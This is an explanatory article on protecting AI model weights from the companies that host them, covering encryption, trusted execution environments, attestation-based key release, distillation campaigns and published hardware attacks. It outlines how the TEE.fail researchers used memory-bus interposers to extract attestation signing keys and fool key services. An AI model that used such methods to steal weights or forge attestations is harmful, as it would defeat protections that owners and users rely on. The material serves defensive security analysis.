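# Hiding model weights from the party that hosts them

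## What does it mean for a host to run a model without knowing its weights?

An AI model of the kind behind today's chat assistants consists of an architecture and weights. The architecture specifies which operations to carry out and in what order. The weights are numbers set during training. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of them, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Anyone who has both the architecture and the weights can run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards.

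Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief who copies the weights gets most of what the owner paid for and then pays only to run the model.

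Running a trained model on new input, called inference, takes many specialised processors. A company that owns a model often has too few, or none where its customers are, so it uses machines controlled by someone else, the host. Whoever controls a computer can normally read its memory, including the weights of a model running on it. Hiding the weights means using the host's machines to get the model's answers without giving the host anything it could use to copy the model.

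### Owner, host and user

The owner holds the rights to the model and wants its weights kept secret. The host runs the model on its own computers. The user sends inputs and receives outputs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, assume that none of these parties trusts the other two. The host also benefits from secrecy, because it wants to assure the owner and the user that it cannot see their data.

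How much the host controls depends on the arrangement. In a cloud, the model's owner rents virtual machines and AI processors and installs its own software on them. The host still has the physical machines and an administrative layer through which its staff may be able to shut down, copy or reconfigure anything the owner rents. If they copied a running machine along with its memory, the copy would contain the weights.

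Some cloud providers sell access to the model itself, through services such as Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI. The host then also runs the inference service and receives the users' questions. An owner may also place copies of a model in a partner's data centre close to the users, which shortens network delays but adds another site and staff that the owner has to trust.

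The last common arrangement puts the model on a customer's own machines, so that host and user are the same party. It appeals to organisations that do not want their data to leave systems they control. The chip maker NVIDIA describes most inference today as a compromise between these customers and the AI companies, which protect their models by serving them only through the cloud. It claims that its hardware lets a model provider keep exclusive control of the weights on a customer's premises. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and weights are hard to protect in this setting because the customer has physical access to the machine for as long as it likes.

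### Why encrypting the stored weights is not enough

Owners can easily encrypt weights on disk. Even RAND's lowest security level includes this encryption on a best-effort basis. It protects the weights from someone who steals a disk or gets into a storage account.

Encrypting the stored weights does not protect them from the host once the model is running. Each layer of the network multiplies numbers derived from the input by weights, and an ordinary processor can do this only if the weights are unencrypted. So the software on the host's machine has to fetch the key, decrypt the weights and load them into memory. A service that runs around the clock keeps them there continuously. An administrator who controls the operating system can then read that memory, attach a debugger to the program or take the key. Encryption in transit has the same limit, because the weights must be decrypted before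 the computation starts.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker can steal the encrypted weights and store them until the key leaks or someone finds a way to break the cipher.

### Hiding the weights and hiding the input are different problems

Much of the research on "private inference" deals with a related problem, in which a user does not want to reveal a medical record or a business plan to the company running the model. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (Yang, Liu and Yao, 2026) uses the usual setting, where a client has a private input and a server has the trained weights. The protocol gives the client its answer while hiding the input from the server and the weights from the client. This protects the model only against the user, because the server holds the weight matrices unencrypted. If the model's owner had rented that server,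 the host could copy them.

*Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (Avitan, Baruch and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the user's data are encrypted but the "model is not necessarily encrypted". When a paper in this field claims that the model stays private, readers need to check which party it is kept private from.

| Arrangement | Can the host read the weights? | Can the host read the user's input? | Can the user read the weights? |
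|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Usual private inference | Yes | No | No |
| Hidden weights only | No | Yes | No |
| Hidden weights and hidden input | No | No | No |
| Hidden weights on a customer's own machines | No | Yes, the input is its own | No, user and host are one party |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting weights and protecting user data as independent aims. A system can pursue either or both, but each needs its own design because weights and user data reach the processor by different paths. A good solution for the second row of the table may therefore contribute little to the third.

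### Homomorphic encryption, secret sharing and trusted hardware

Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The host adds and multiplies ciphertexts without being able to read them, and whoever holds the key decrypts the result. It matches what the same arithmetic would have given on the unencrypted numbers, up to a small error in some schemes. Usually the user encrypts the input. To hide a model from its host, the owner has to encrypt the weights as well as the input or instead of it, which changes both the amount of computation and who may hold the key. The common schemes support only addition and multiplication, so other steps of a language model, such as picking the most probable next word, have to be approximated with those two operations. In June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged the technique not yet mature enough for AI inference at the scale and speed required.

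Secret sharing splits each weight into pieces, called shares, that reveal nothing about the weight until enough of them are combined. With two servers, the owner can give one a random number and the other the difference between that number and the weight, using arithmetic that wraps around like a clock face, so each server's share looks like noise. Multiparty computation protocols let the servers compute the model's answer from their shares by exchanging messages, without ever reconstructing the weights. The weights can be reconstructed, however, if enough servers pool their shares or if one attacker breaks into enough of them. Cryptographers call the assumption that this will not happen the non-collusion assumption. Yang and colleagues also use shares, but they split data between the client and a server that already knows the weights, so their protocol does not need a second host.

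A trusted execution environment, or TEE, instead runs the computation on readable weights inside a part of a processor or a virtual machine that the hardware closes off from the machine's operator. Not even the operating system can read its memory, and the hardware switches off debugging tools inside it. The TEE also produces an attestation, a statement of which hardware and software are running, signed with a key in the hardware. The owner sends the decryption key only after checking the attestation. Most of the multiplication in AI work happens on separate accelerator chips, so the protection has to extend to those chips and to their connection with the main processor. NVIDIA's H100 is one accelerator with such protection built in. The owner no longer has to trust the host's staff, but does have to trust the hardware's design and manufacture, as well as the program inside the TEE, which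 can read the weights and must not leak them.

### How far a dishonest host might go

Cryptographers sort adversaries by behaviour. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but keeps everything it sees and tries to learn from it. A malicious party may also send false messages, alter data or run a different program from the agreed one. Yang and colleagues prove their protocol secure only against semi-honest parties, and the same is true of the earlier systems they build on. Such a proof gives an owner no assurance about a host that tampers with the computation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume a stronger attacker for TEEs, one who controls every machine and network outside the protected area.

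The threat from a host depends on its means as well as its behaviour, since a malicious intelligence service has far greater means than a malicious student. RAND's report, which draws on interviews with some thirty experts, grades those means using five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a system at that level should withstand.

| Level | Attacker to withstand | Examples |
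|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers making wholly untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority work |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
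| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that those states put first |

RAND drew up the scale for AI companies defending their own systems, but it also applies fairly well to hosts. A dishonest administrator at a cloud company is roughly an SL3 threat. A state that breaks into the cloud company or compels it to cooperate is an SL4 or SL5 threat. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to secure their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power domestically. It recommends TEEs from SL4 upwards.

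RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the measures for SL3 would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed a design for SL5. The design relies on purpose-built facilities with strict internal partitions and one-way data links, so a few racks in somebody else's cloud would fall far short of it.

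### What the outputs and the architecture give away

Even if a model's weights stay perfectly secret, a developer can train a second model on its outputs, which is called distillation. AI companies routinely distill their own models to get smaller, cheaper versions, but a competitor can do it too. Model extraction, in the narrow sense, is the attempt to work out some or all of the weights themselves from the model's responses. RAND listed both among 38 ways of attacking a model's weights, and in 2024 the main point its experts agreed on was that the feasibility of such AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

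Evidence from 2026 removes much of the doubt about the scale of distillation. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026), in which they named six Chinese firms and called distillation the core of the firms' development strategy. The agencies say Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3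 model.

These figures come from a company with a commercial grievance and from one government accusing firms in a rival country. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has publicly rejected the claims. A count of exchanges also measures the effort put into copying, not the quality of the copy. Tom's Hardware describes the DeepSeek and Kimi models as not quite as capable as the American frontier models but much cheaper to develop, and treats distillation's role in them as speculation. On that account, distillation produces a strong competitor with different weights. The remedies are not cryptographic. The agencies advise AI companies to look for suspicious accounts and traffic, and to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation.

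A host may have an easier way to collect such data than any of these accounts. In one of the two designs that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the user's encrypted connection ends at the host, which decrypts the question and passes it on to the TEE. Such a host could record every paying user's questions and answers and use them as training data. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have already been buying logs of other people's conversations with the models. In the other design, the host cannot read the user's traffic because it stays encrypted until it is inside the TEE. Hiding the input is a separate problem from hiding the weights, but it also gives the owner some protection against distillation by the host.

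The architecture may leak as well. With homomorphic encryption or secret sharing, the host's machines carry out the model's operations on disguised numbers, so the host ordinarily knows the operations, their order and the sizes of the matrices, which make up most of the architecture. A TEE can hide more of this. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the protected program is a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets, and the architecture arrives encrypted along with the weights. The size of the encrypted file and the time the model takes to answer would still give the host some clues about the architecture.

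RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, wherever the model runs, because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize and many more people need to know it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) makes the same point about design know-how in general, some of which an engineer can pass on in a brief conversation. An owner would be prudent to assume that a determined host will eventually learn the architecture, though a rival with only the architecture must still gather the data and pay for the training.

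## How are weights released only to hardware that has proved what it is running?

With a TEE, anyone may hold the encrypted weights, but the owner has to control the key that decrypts them. Much of the protection depends on how the owner checks the TEE's attestation and on who runs the service that releases the key.

### From encrypted file to running model

In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the owner first encrypts the weights with a data key, a random number a few dozen bytes long, and then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays inside a key service. Cryptographers call this envelope encryption. The key service handles only the data key. Sending it the weights would be awkward, because a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. The owner can keep the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key together in ordinary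 cloud storage, because a thief who takes both still lacks the second key.

Next, an ordinary program on the host's machine starts the TEE and copies the encrypted weights into it. The TEE has no network connection of its own, so its messages to storage, the key service and users all pass through a channel the host operates. The host can delay, drop or alter any of them.

While the TEE starts, the hardware computes and signs a hash of the boot code, the operating system and the program that will run the model. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the signing key in the Blackwell generation of GPUs (NVIDIA's accelerator chips) is fused into the silicon and never exposed to software, firmware or the host. The scheme depends on these keys staying secret, because anyone who extracts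 one, as researchers did in the physical attack named TEE.fail, can sign false statements for an unprotected machine.

The program in the TEE also generates a fresh key pair, and the hardware includes the public key in the signed statement. The host carries the messages, so if the public key were sent separately, the host could substitute its own and receive a data key that it could decrypt. Replacing the key inside the signed statement makes the statement invalid.

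The key service must now check the statement. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* divides this check among several programs. An agent inside the protected virtual machine collects evidence from the CPU and GPU and sends it to a key broker outside. The broker forwards it to an attestation service, which compares the measurements with a list of known good values. For specialised chips, the attestation service can pass the evidence to a checking service run by the manufacturer, NVIDIA or Intel. If everything matches, the agent receives a token and uses it to request the key.

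Both the CPU and the GPU have to pass, because a genuine CPU TEE connected to an unprotected GPU would send the weights to a chip whose memory the host might be able to read. An owner who relies on the manufacturers' checking services also depends on those companies for both the chip and the verdict on it.

Finally, the key service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the TEE's newly generated public key and sends it back. Only the TEE has the matching private key. The program inside decrypts the weights in protected memory, loads them onto the GPU and starts answering questions. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it adds no delay to individual requests. Users can check the same kind of attestation statement before they send anything, which protects their data but does not make the weights any more secret.

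The rules in the key service need as much care as the hardware. Some TEEs can start in a debug mode that lets an outsider watch the program run. If the rules allow the key to be released to a TEE in that mode, the host can read the weights.

### Where should the key service run?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places: the cloud that hosts the model, a machine belonging to the owner, and the TEE itself.

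The most convenient place to keep the decryption key is the host's own cloud, since large cloud providers sell key services that can already check attestations. A good service never reveals the key and only performs decryptions for callers its policy permits. But an attacker can then succeed without learning the key by getting permission, which anyone able to edit the policy can grant.

In one example, an owner that uses Amazon's cloud, AWS, loses control of its administrator account. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and identifies the key that protects them. One simple edit to the policy gives the attacker permission to decrypt the weights, and the attacker then uses the key service to do so. A better TEE would not prevent this attack, because the attack never touches the TEE.

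The host could get the same result without stealing an account, because it runs the key service and has physical access to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this arrangement can't assure the owner that the host is unable to read the weights. They raise the same objection to any party other than the owner running the key service if only software rules protect it. A cloud key service may still protect well against outsiders, but it is a poor choice for an owner worried about the cloud company itself.

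An owner can instead run the key service on its own machine, in its own building or at a different cloud company, so that the host can't edit the release policy. But the connection between the TEE and the key service then crosses an outside network, and the owner has to do the difficult engineering of storing keys safely and validating attestations correctly. If its software checks the signature badly, an attacker can substitute a malicious program and still receive the key. Attackers also have more reason to target the owner's staff. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design does not cover.

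Some hosts have begun to sell this arrangement. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, announced in October 2026 that customers could keep the keys to their stored data in systems they already run, including another cloud's key service. With CoreWeave's attestation service, a customer's key system can withhold the keys until it receives valid evidence about the machine.

The remaining option is to run the key service inside the TEE. The key is created there and never leaves, so no administrator can read it. RAND's two highest security levels call for keys isolated in this way, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that models at those levels effectively need the key service inside the TEE. This option is also the hardest to build, because some TEEs have no permanent storage and no reproducible private source of random numbers, so they cannot easily recover a key after a restart.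 One workaround is a TEE that never shuts down and keeps the key in its encrypted memory. The owner also gives up some control, because it cannot withhold a key that is already on the host's premises.

For an owner who mainly distrusts the host, running the service on its own machine seems the natural choice, provided it has the engineers to do this well. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each time the service is used to decrypt the weights, wherever it runs. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline except when a TEE needs to load the weights, which is little trouble if machines restart rarely.

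### Why approved code can still leak the weights

An attestation identifies the program running in the TEE but doesn't show that the program is safe. The program must be able to decrypt the weights, and it can send data outside the TEE, so a few extra lines of code could leak the weights. The hardware would measure and sign the altered program like any other. Someone therefore has to read the source code before the owner adds the program's measurements to the approved list.

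Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose that the owner and the host share the loader's source code, or publish it so that users can read it too. Publishing it need not reveal anything about the model, because the loader is generic and can load many different models. For the same reason, it should rarely change, so an audit should stay useful for some time.

Reading the source code is not enough, because the TEE runs a compiled program, and whoever compiles it can add something that the source doesn't contain. The owner cannot rule out added code that copies the weights if the host compiles the program, and the host and users have the same worry about their data if the owner compiles it. An intruder in the build system could deceive all of them.

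A reproducible build, in which the same source always produces exactly the same file, solves much of this problem. One party publishes the file, the others build it themselves, and everyone compares the results. Every stage has to be reproducible: compiling the program, putting it into a container image (a package with the libraries it needs) and turning that into an image for the TEE. Where the developers can't manage this, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using tools that compare a compiled program with its source, or a third-party image that has already gone through such checks.

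The build tools also need checking. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk about SGX, an early TEE from Intel. The talk showed developers downloading build tools over an unencrypted connection, so someone with access to the network could have inserted malware into them. Comparing independent builds would not reveal the malware if every party had downloaded the same infected tool.

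NVIDIA asks for less. It says the parties can usually agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network paths and rules for logging and key release without unrestricted access to each other's source code, though high-assurance deployments may still call for source review or reproducible builds. The difference is partly because the model owner controls what goes into the protected virtual machine in NVIDIA's architecture. The owner has less reason to fear a hidden copying function in software it assembled itself, and the customer has more reason to want an audit.

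Ordinary bugs may be the greater danger to such an owner. The protected machine contains an operating system kernel, a large machine-learning library and code that has to process whatever users send. A flaw in that code could let an attacker use a crafted input to take control of the program while the weights are in its memory. Attestation would not help, because the machine would still be running the software the owner approved. On a customer's own premises, the host is also the user and can try as many such inputs as it likes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise owners to strip the image down to the libraries it needs and to audit those that remain. This reduces the risk, but a library that runs a modern language model is still a lot of code to audit.

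Once someone finds a bug in the approved software, the owner has to remove the old version from the approved list as well as install the new one. If the old version stays on the list, an attacker can run it on genuine hardware, obtain a valid attestation and the key, and exploit the bug. Security researchers call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave" ("enclave" is another word for a TEE).

### Extending protection to GPUs and the links between them

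CPUs had TEEs before GPUs did, so one makeshift solution is to attach an ordinary accelerator to a CPU TEE and arrange the hardware so that only the TEE can use it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure, because data travels between the chips unencrypted.

NVIDIA built protection into the GPU with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. According to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025), the CPU's TEE encrypts the weights before they enter the PCIe bus, which connects the CPU to the GPU. The GPU then decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory, and hardware firewalls block the host's operating system and administrators from reading that region.

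Large models often have to be split across several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Protecting each GPU is of limited use if the host can read the traffic between them. Blackwell systems such as the HGX B200 and B300 encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. The next generation, Vera Rubin, extends protection to a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a system called the NVL72. VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to cover CPUs, GPUs and NVLink across a whole rack.

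Owners may have to wait for Rubin's protection, which CoreWeave still described in October 2026 as something it intended to offer. It expected the eight-GPU version of the hardware in the last quarter of the year and planned to start with selected bare-metal machines, which customers rent without a virtual machine.

An owner that protects its weights on NVIDIA hardware could still lose them on another company's chips. Google's accelerators, called TPUs, did not yet support confidential computing when elsiejang1 surveyed the field in a newsletter post, *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. elsiejang1 also points out that Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as NVIDIA's, and that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them.

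### What the protection costs in speed

According to NVIDIA, encryption slows the GPU in two ways. The CPU takes longer to hand each piece of work to the GPU securely, which matters most when the pieces are small. Data also move more slowly from the CPU to the GPU because they must be encrypted.

In July 2026, NVIDIA published measurements for Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, on an HGX B300 system. The test stored the weights at eight bits each. It ran the model in a virtual machine, first with confidential computing off and then with it on, and changed nothing else. Each answer was 1,024 tokens long.

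| Requests processed at once | Throughput lost, 1,024-token inputs | Throughput lost, 8,192-token inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of these fourteen settings reach that figure, and the average loss is 3.9%. The time per output token changes by similar amounts, at most 8.1%. For short inputs, the loss rises from 2.0% with four requests to 7.5% with 128. This is a little puzzling, because larger batches give the GPU more work per handover, which NVIDIA's explanation suggests should reduce the loss.

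These numbers may be a favourable case, because NVIDIA tested its own product and engineers had modified the inference software to work around delays that the encryption causes. Both runs used a virtual machine, so the comparison leaves out any slowdown from the virtual machine itself. NVIDIA says it measured the delay before the first token, but the published table does not include it. Still, an owner that lost 7.5% of its throughput could make up for it with about 8% more GPUs. That expense is modest compared with the cost of training a leading model, so the slowdown seems unlikely to deter owners.

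### Who protects weights this way?

VentureBeat reports a survey by an industry consortium and the research firm IDC in which 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production and another 57% were piloting it. Some 84% had difficulty validating attestations, the step on which key release depends. The survey covered confidential computing of every kind, so it gives little idea of how many organisations use it to hide a model from its host.

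NVIDIA's reference architecture divides responsibility among the parties so that the people who run the machines don't need access to the weights.

| Party | What the others rely on it for | What it must not get |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider (the owner) | Defining the approved software and the rules for key release | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and operational logs |
| Customer | Deciding which data may enter and what the logs may keep | Unencrypted weights and model keys |
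| Platform operator (the host) | Keeping the service available and starting it correctly | Unencrypted weights, model keys and decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Correct measurements and patches | Model keys, unless it also runs the key service |
| Key-release authority | Enforcing the rules and keeping a record of releases | By default, administrative control of the host's machines |

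In this scheme, the key-release authority alone can undo the protection by an administrative decision, so an owner would do well to keep that role for itself. NVIDIA states that the architecture does not protect against side channels (clues such as timing or power use) or physical attack, which is a serious gap for a product it promotes for use on customers' own premises.

Public evidence that owners rely on such systems for valuable weights is thin. Google's Gemini is the most prominent example. When NVIDIA first announced that Gemini would run on customers' premises, it claimed this would protect both users' data and the owner's model. By April 2026, Gemini was in preview on Google Distributed Cloud, which runs Google's services at sites the customer chooses, according to IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026). IT-Online mentions encrypted prompts and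 fine-tuning data, but not encrypted weights.

In May, NVIDIA reported that Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on Dell's servers. Dell's *Choice Without Compromise* specifies Gemini 3 Flash, from Google's lighter line of models, and presents the product as a way to meet rules on data protection and sovereignty. Google clearly has reason to hide its weights from these customers, and the same TEE could protect both the weights and the customers' data. But the sellers mostly advertise the system as privacy for the buyer.

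The case of SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, is less advanced, and it's safest to count it as an announcement. NVIDIA announced in May 2026 that SpaceXAI would bring its latest models to Dell's on-premises systems, with confidential computing protecting the weights and customers' data. Dell mentions the models in its own description of the plan, but not confidential computing for them. On a product page, NVIDIA lists the partnership among its success stories and describes it in the present tense, but doesn't name a customer that runs the models.

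Deepgram, which makes speech-recognition and voice models, says explicitly that it wants to protect its weights. On 1 June, Deepgram (2026) announced a partnership with the security company Fortanix, under which it "can leverage" Fortanix's software and NVIDIA's hardware when customers host its models themselves. Fortanix's *Enabling Secure Enterprise Voice AI While Protecting Proprietary Models and Sensitive Data* describes Deepgram as already using the product, with keys that unlock the weights only under approved conditions. Neither company names a customer or gives a number of installations. The arrangement suits Deepgram's business, though, because it already sells models that run on customers' machines and so already risks having them copied.

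One deployment of a Deepgram model in TEEs does appear to be in use, but its aim is to keep the data that pass through the model private. Deepgram describes how Prem AI, a company that sells private AI services, runs the Nova-3 speech model on its own systems inside TEEs, with the data in encrypted memory during inference. Prem AI is the host here, and nothing in the description indicates that Deepgram withholds the weights from it.

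## Can weights be taken back once a flaw is found in the hardware?

The owner cannot delete a copy of the weights that someone else already has. When researchers find a flaw in a TEE, the owner can refuse to release keys to machines of that kind, reject the certificates of compromised chips and require new firmware. These steps only affect who can get the weights from then on. A host that has already copied them keeps a working model, which runs without a key, a certificate or contact with the owner.

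### Forged attestations and leaking memory

A TEE can fail to protect an owner's weights in two ways. In the first, an attacker extracts a key that signs attestations and uses it to pass off an unprotected machine as a TEE. The owner's key service then sends the data key to that machine, and the weights never enter a TEE. In the second, the attestation is true and the approved program is running on genuine hardware, but the attacker reads secrets from memory that the hardware was supposed to protect.

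Revocation is more useful against forgery. A forger has to ask the key service for each new model's data key, so it can't use a stolen signing key to get later models once the owner rejects that signing key. An owner that kept a log can also look up which data keys it released to machines with the flaw and treat those models as possibly stolen. But the forger still has any data key it already received, and encrypting the stored weights again with a new key does not help if the forger kept the old encrypted file.

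When memory leaks from a genuine TEE, the log of key releases contains nothing unusual, because every release was legitimate. The owner can refuse the next request, but a TEE normally requests the key only at start-up. Until the machine restarts, the weights stay in its memory and the attacker can keep reading them. The owner can tell the host to shut the machine down. This works if the host is honest and the attacker is an intruder, but a dishonest host can ignore the instruction.

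Revocation also depends on up-to-date information. NVIDIA gives each H100 its own certificate, which it can revoke. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, warns that sites with no outside connection may be checking against stale revocation data. Some customers want a model on their own premises so that they can run it without an outside connection.

### How TEE.fail obtained a signing key

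TEE.fail, an attack that researchers announced in October 2025, produced both kinds of failure. Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe it in *TEE.fail*, a poster for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They fitted a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's memory module and its slot, which let them record the traffic between the processor and that module. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but theirs cost under $1,000 because they built it from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

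The processor encrypts this traffic deterministically, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who can't decrypt the data can still recognise when the same data is written there again.

To use this, the researchers altered the server's operating system so that the data they wanted went to the module they were watching, and forced the processor to keep fetching it from there. When Intel's software signs an attestation, it fills a table with precomputed values and then looks up entries in an order that depends on a secret number. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of each entry as the table filled, and later matched each lookup to an entry. Each match revealed a few bits of the secret number, and watching a single signing operation gave them the whole number, from which they could calculate the signing key.

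The key came from a machine that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. With it, the researchers could use any processor to sign any statement about SGX or TDX, Intel's newer TEE for whole virtual machines.

Researchers got past NVIDIA's check without compromising a GPU. The GPU's attestation does not identify which virtual machine the GPU is serving, so they presented an attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran a chat interface for a language model with no protection, and it still passed attestation for NVIDIA's confidential computing. A key service that required evidence from both the CPU and the GPU would probably have sent the weights to that machine.

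Chuang and colleagues also showed that protecting the signing keys would not be enough. Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep transactions private, gives every participating machine the same master key. The researchers read a different private key directly out of a genuine enclave and used it to get the master key, without forging anything. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025), they ran their attacks on copies of the services, not on the live networks.

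An owner of weights relies on a similar private key, which the TEE generates to receive the data key. Reading the weights themselves this way would probably be harder, because the method works best on data with few possible values. But this gives the owner little protection, since the data key decrypts the whole file.

### What the chip makers replied

Intel and AMD responded on the day of the announcement. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that the attack reaches its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and its Xeon 6 line. Intel considers physical attacks of this type out of scope, meaning that it does not promise its TEEs will withstand them. AMD takes the same position on SEV-SNP, its TEE for virtual machines, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and says it plans no mitigations.

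An Intel spokesman told Goodin that fuller protection would add significantly to the cost of running the machines. It is also difficult to engineer. The first version of SGX encrypted only a few hundred megabytes of memory, so Intel could use stronger encryption, in which repeated data look different each time. Servers may need to encrypt terabytes, and the stronger method slows them down badly at that size.

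NVIDIA replied less directly, telling Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs. This isn't very reassuring, because TDX is one of the protections that TEE.fail broke.

NVIDIA had earlier set itself a more ambitious goal. Nertney's paper listed "basic physical attacks" among the threats the H100 should resist, and specified that interposers on the PCIe and memory buses should not be able to leak data or code. It excluded only "sophisticated" physical attacks. NVIDIA's encryption of data moving to and from the GPU changes with every message, so an eavesdropper can't recognise repeats. But the virtual machine's own memory depends on the CPU maker's encryption, which TEE.fail exploits.

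Ruling out physical attacks is reasonable if the owner trusts the security of the host's building and fears only hackers. Large clouds have strict physical security, and a thief would need to get in and also take over the server's operating system. But a host that is itself the adversary already has both kinds of access. Chuang and colleagues point out that server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, while many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator. An owner who rules out physical attacks therefore still has to place much of that trust in the host.

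The attack is easier still on a customer's own premises, where the attacker doesn't have to smuggle anything past a guard or hide bulky equipment. Even at a well-guarded site, one visit may be enough. Goodin describes a version of the device that fits in a 17-inch briefcase and an attack that takes about three minutes, after which nobody has to connect the device again.

Buyers could easily miss this limit. Goodin found more than a dozen organisations that gave confusing or false assurances about TEEs. NVIDIA claimed protection against anyone with physical access to the servers, and Anthropic wrote that an enclave "includes protections against physical attacks".

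### Attacks before and after TEE.fail

TEE.fail followed two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, which researchers published in September 2025. Both used interposers and relied on deterministic encryption, but they worked only with the older DDR4 memory. Intel says both were specific to its third-generation Xeon platforms. TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers. HyperTheft, from 2024, is more relevant to a model's owner because it extracted weights by analysing patterns in ciphertext, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

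Some attacks don't require anyone to open the server. Unmitigated Risk lists StackWarp, published in January 2026, which exploits a bug in AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. An attacker can interfere with a program inside a protected virtual machine by switching a processor setting on and off. An administrator could do this through software, so TEEs are meant to resist it. Another 2026 attack, TDXRay, reconstructed users' prompts word for word from protected virtual machines by monitoring how a language model's software used the processor's cache. It threatens users' input more than the weights.

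The blog also reports that in March 2026 a researcher extracted a root key for SGX from Intel's Gemini Lake chips. The key is in the chips' fuses, so Intel cannot patch it.

Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes attacks that flip bits in a GPU's memory and use the errors to read and write all of the CPU's memory. Most of the attacks work only if the computer's owner leaves a memory-protection feature off, but one works with it on. The researchers demonstrated them on the RTX A6000, which predates NVIDIA's first GPUs with confidential computing. The attacks suggest that GPU memory is less safe than many people assumed, but they aren't evidence that the H100's protection fails.

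### Secrets that SGX has already lost

Two products gave valuable secrets to attested machines years before AI companies began doing the same with weights. In *SoK: SGX.Fail*, Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues extracted both products' secrets.

Three years before TEE.fail, researchers bought a server and registered it as a node on Secret Network. They didn't have the deposit needed to propose new blocks, but a node that only followed the network just had to pass attestation. Theirs passed, and the network sent the master key to its enclave. They then extracted the key with ÆPIC Leak, a processor flaw that other researchers had already made public.

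The network had not changed this key since launching private contracts in September 2020, so the key could decrypt the whole history of private transactions. The operators responded by refusing machines with the flaw. A new master key would have protected future transactions, but van Schaik and colleagues note that no one can ever guarantee the privacy of transactions made under the old one.

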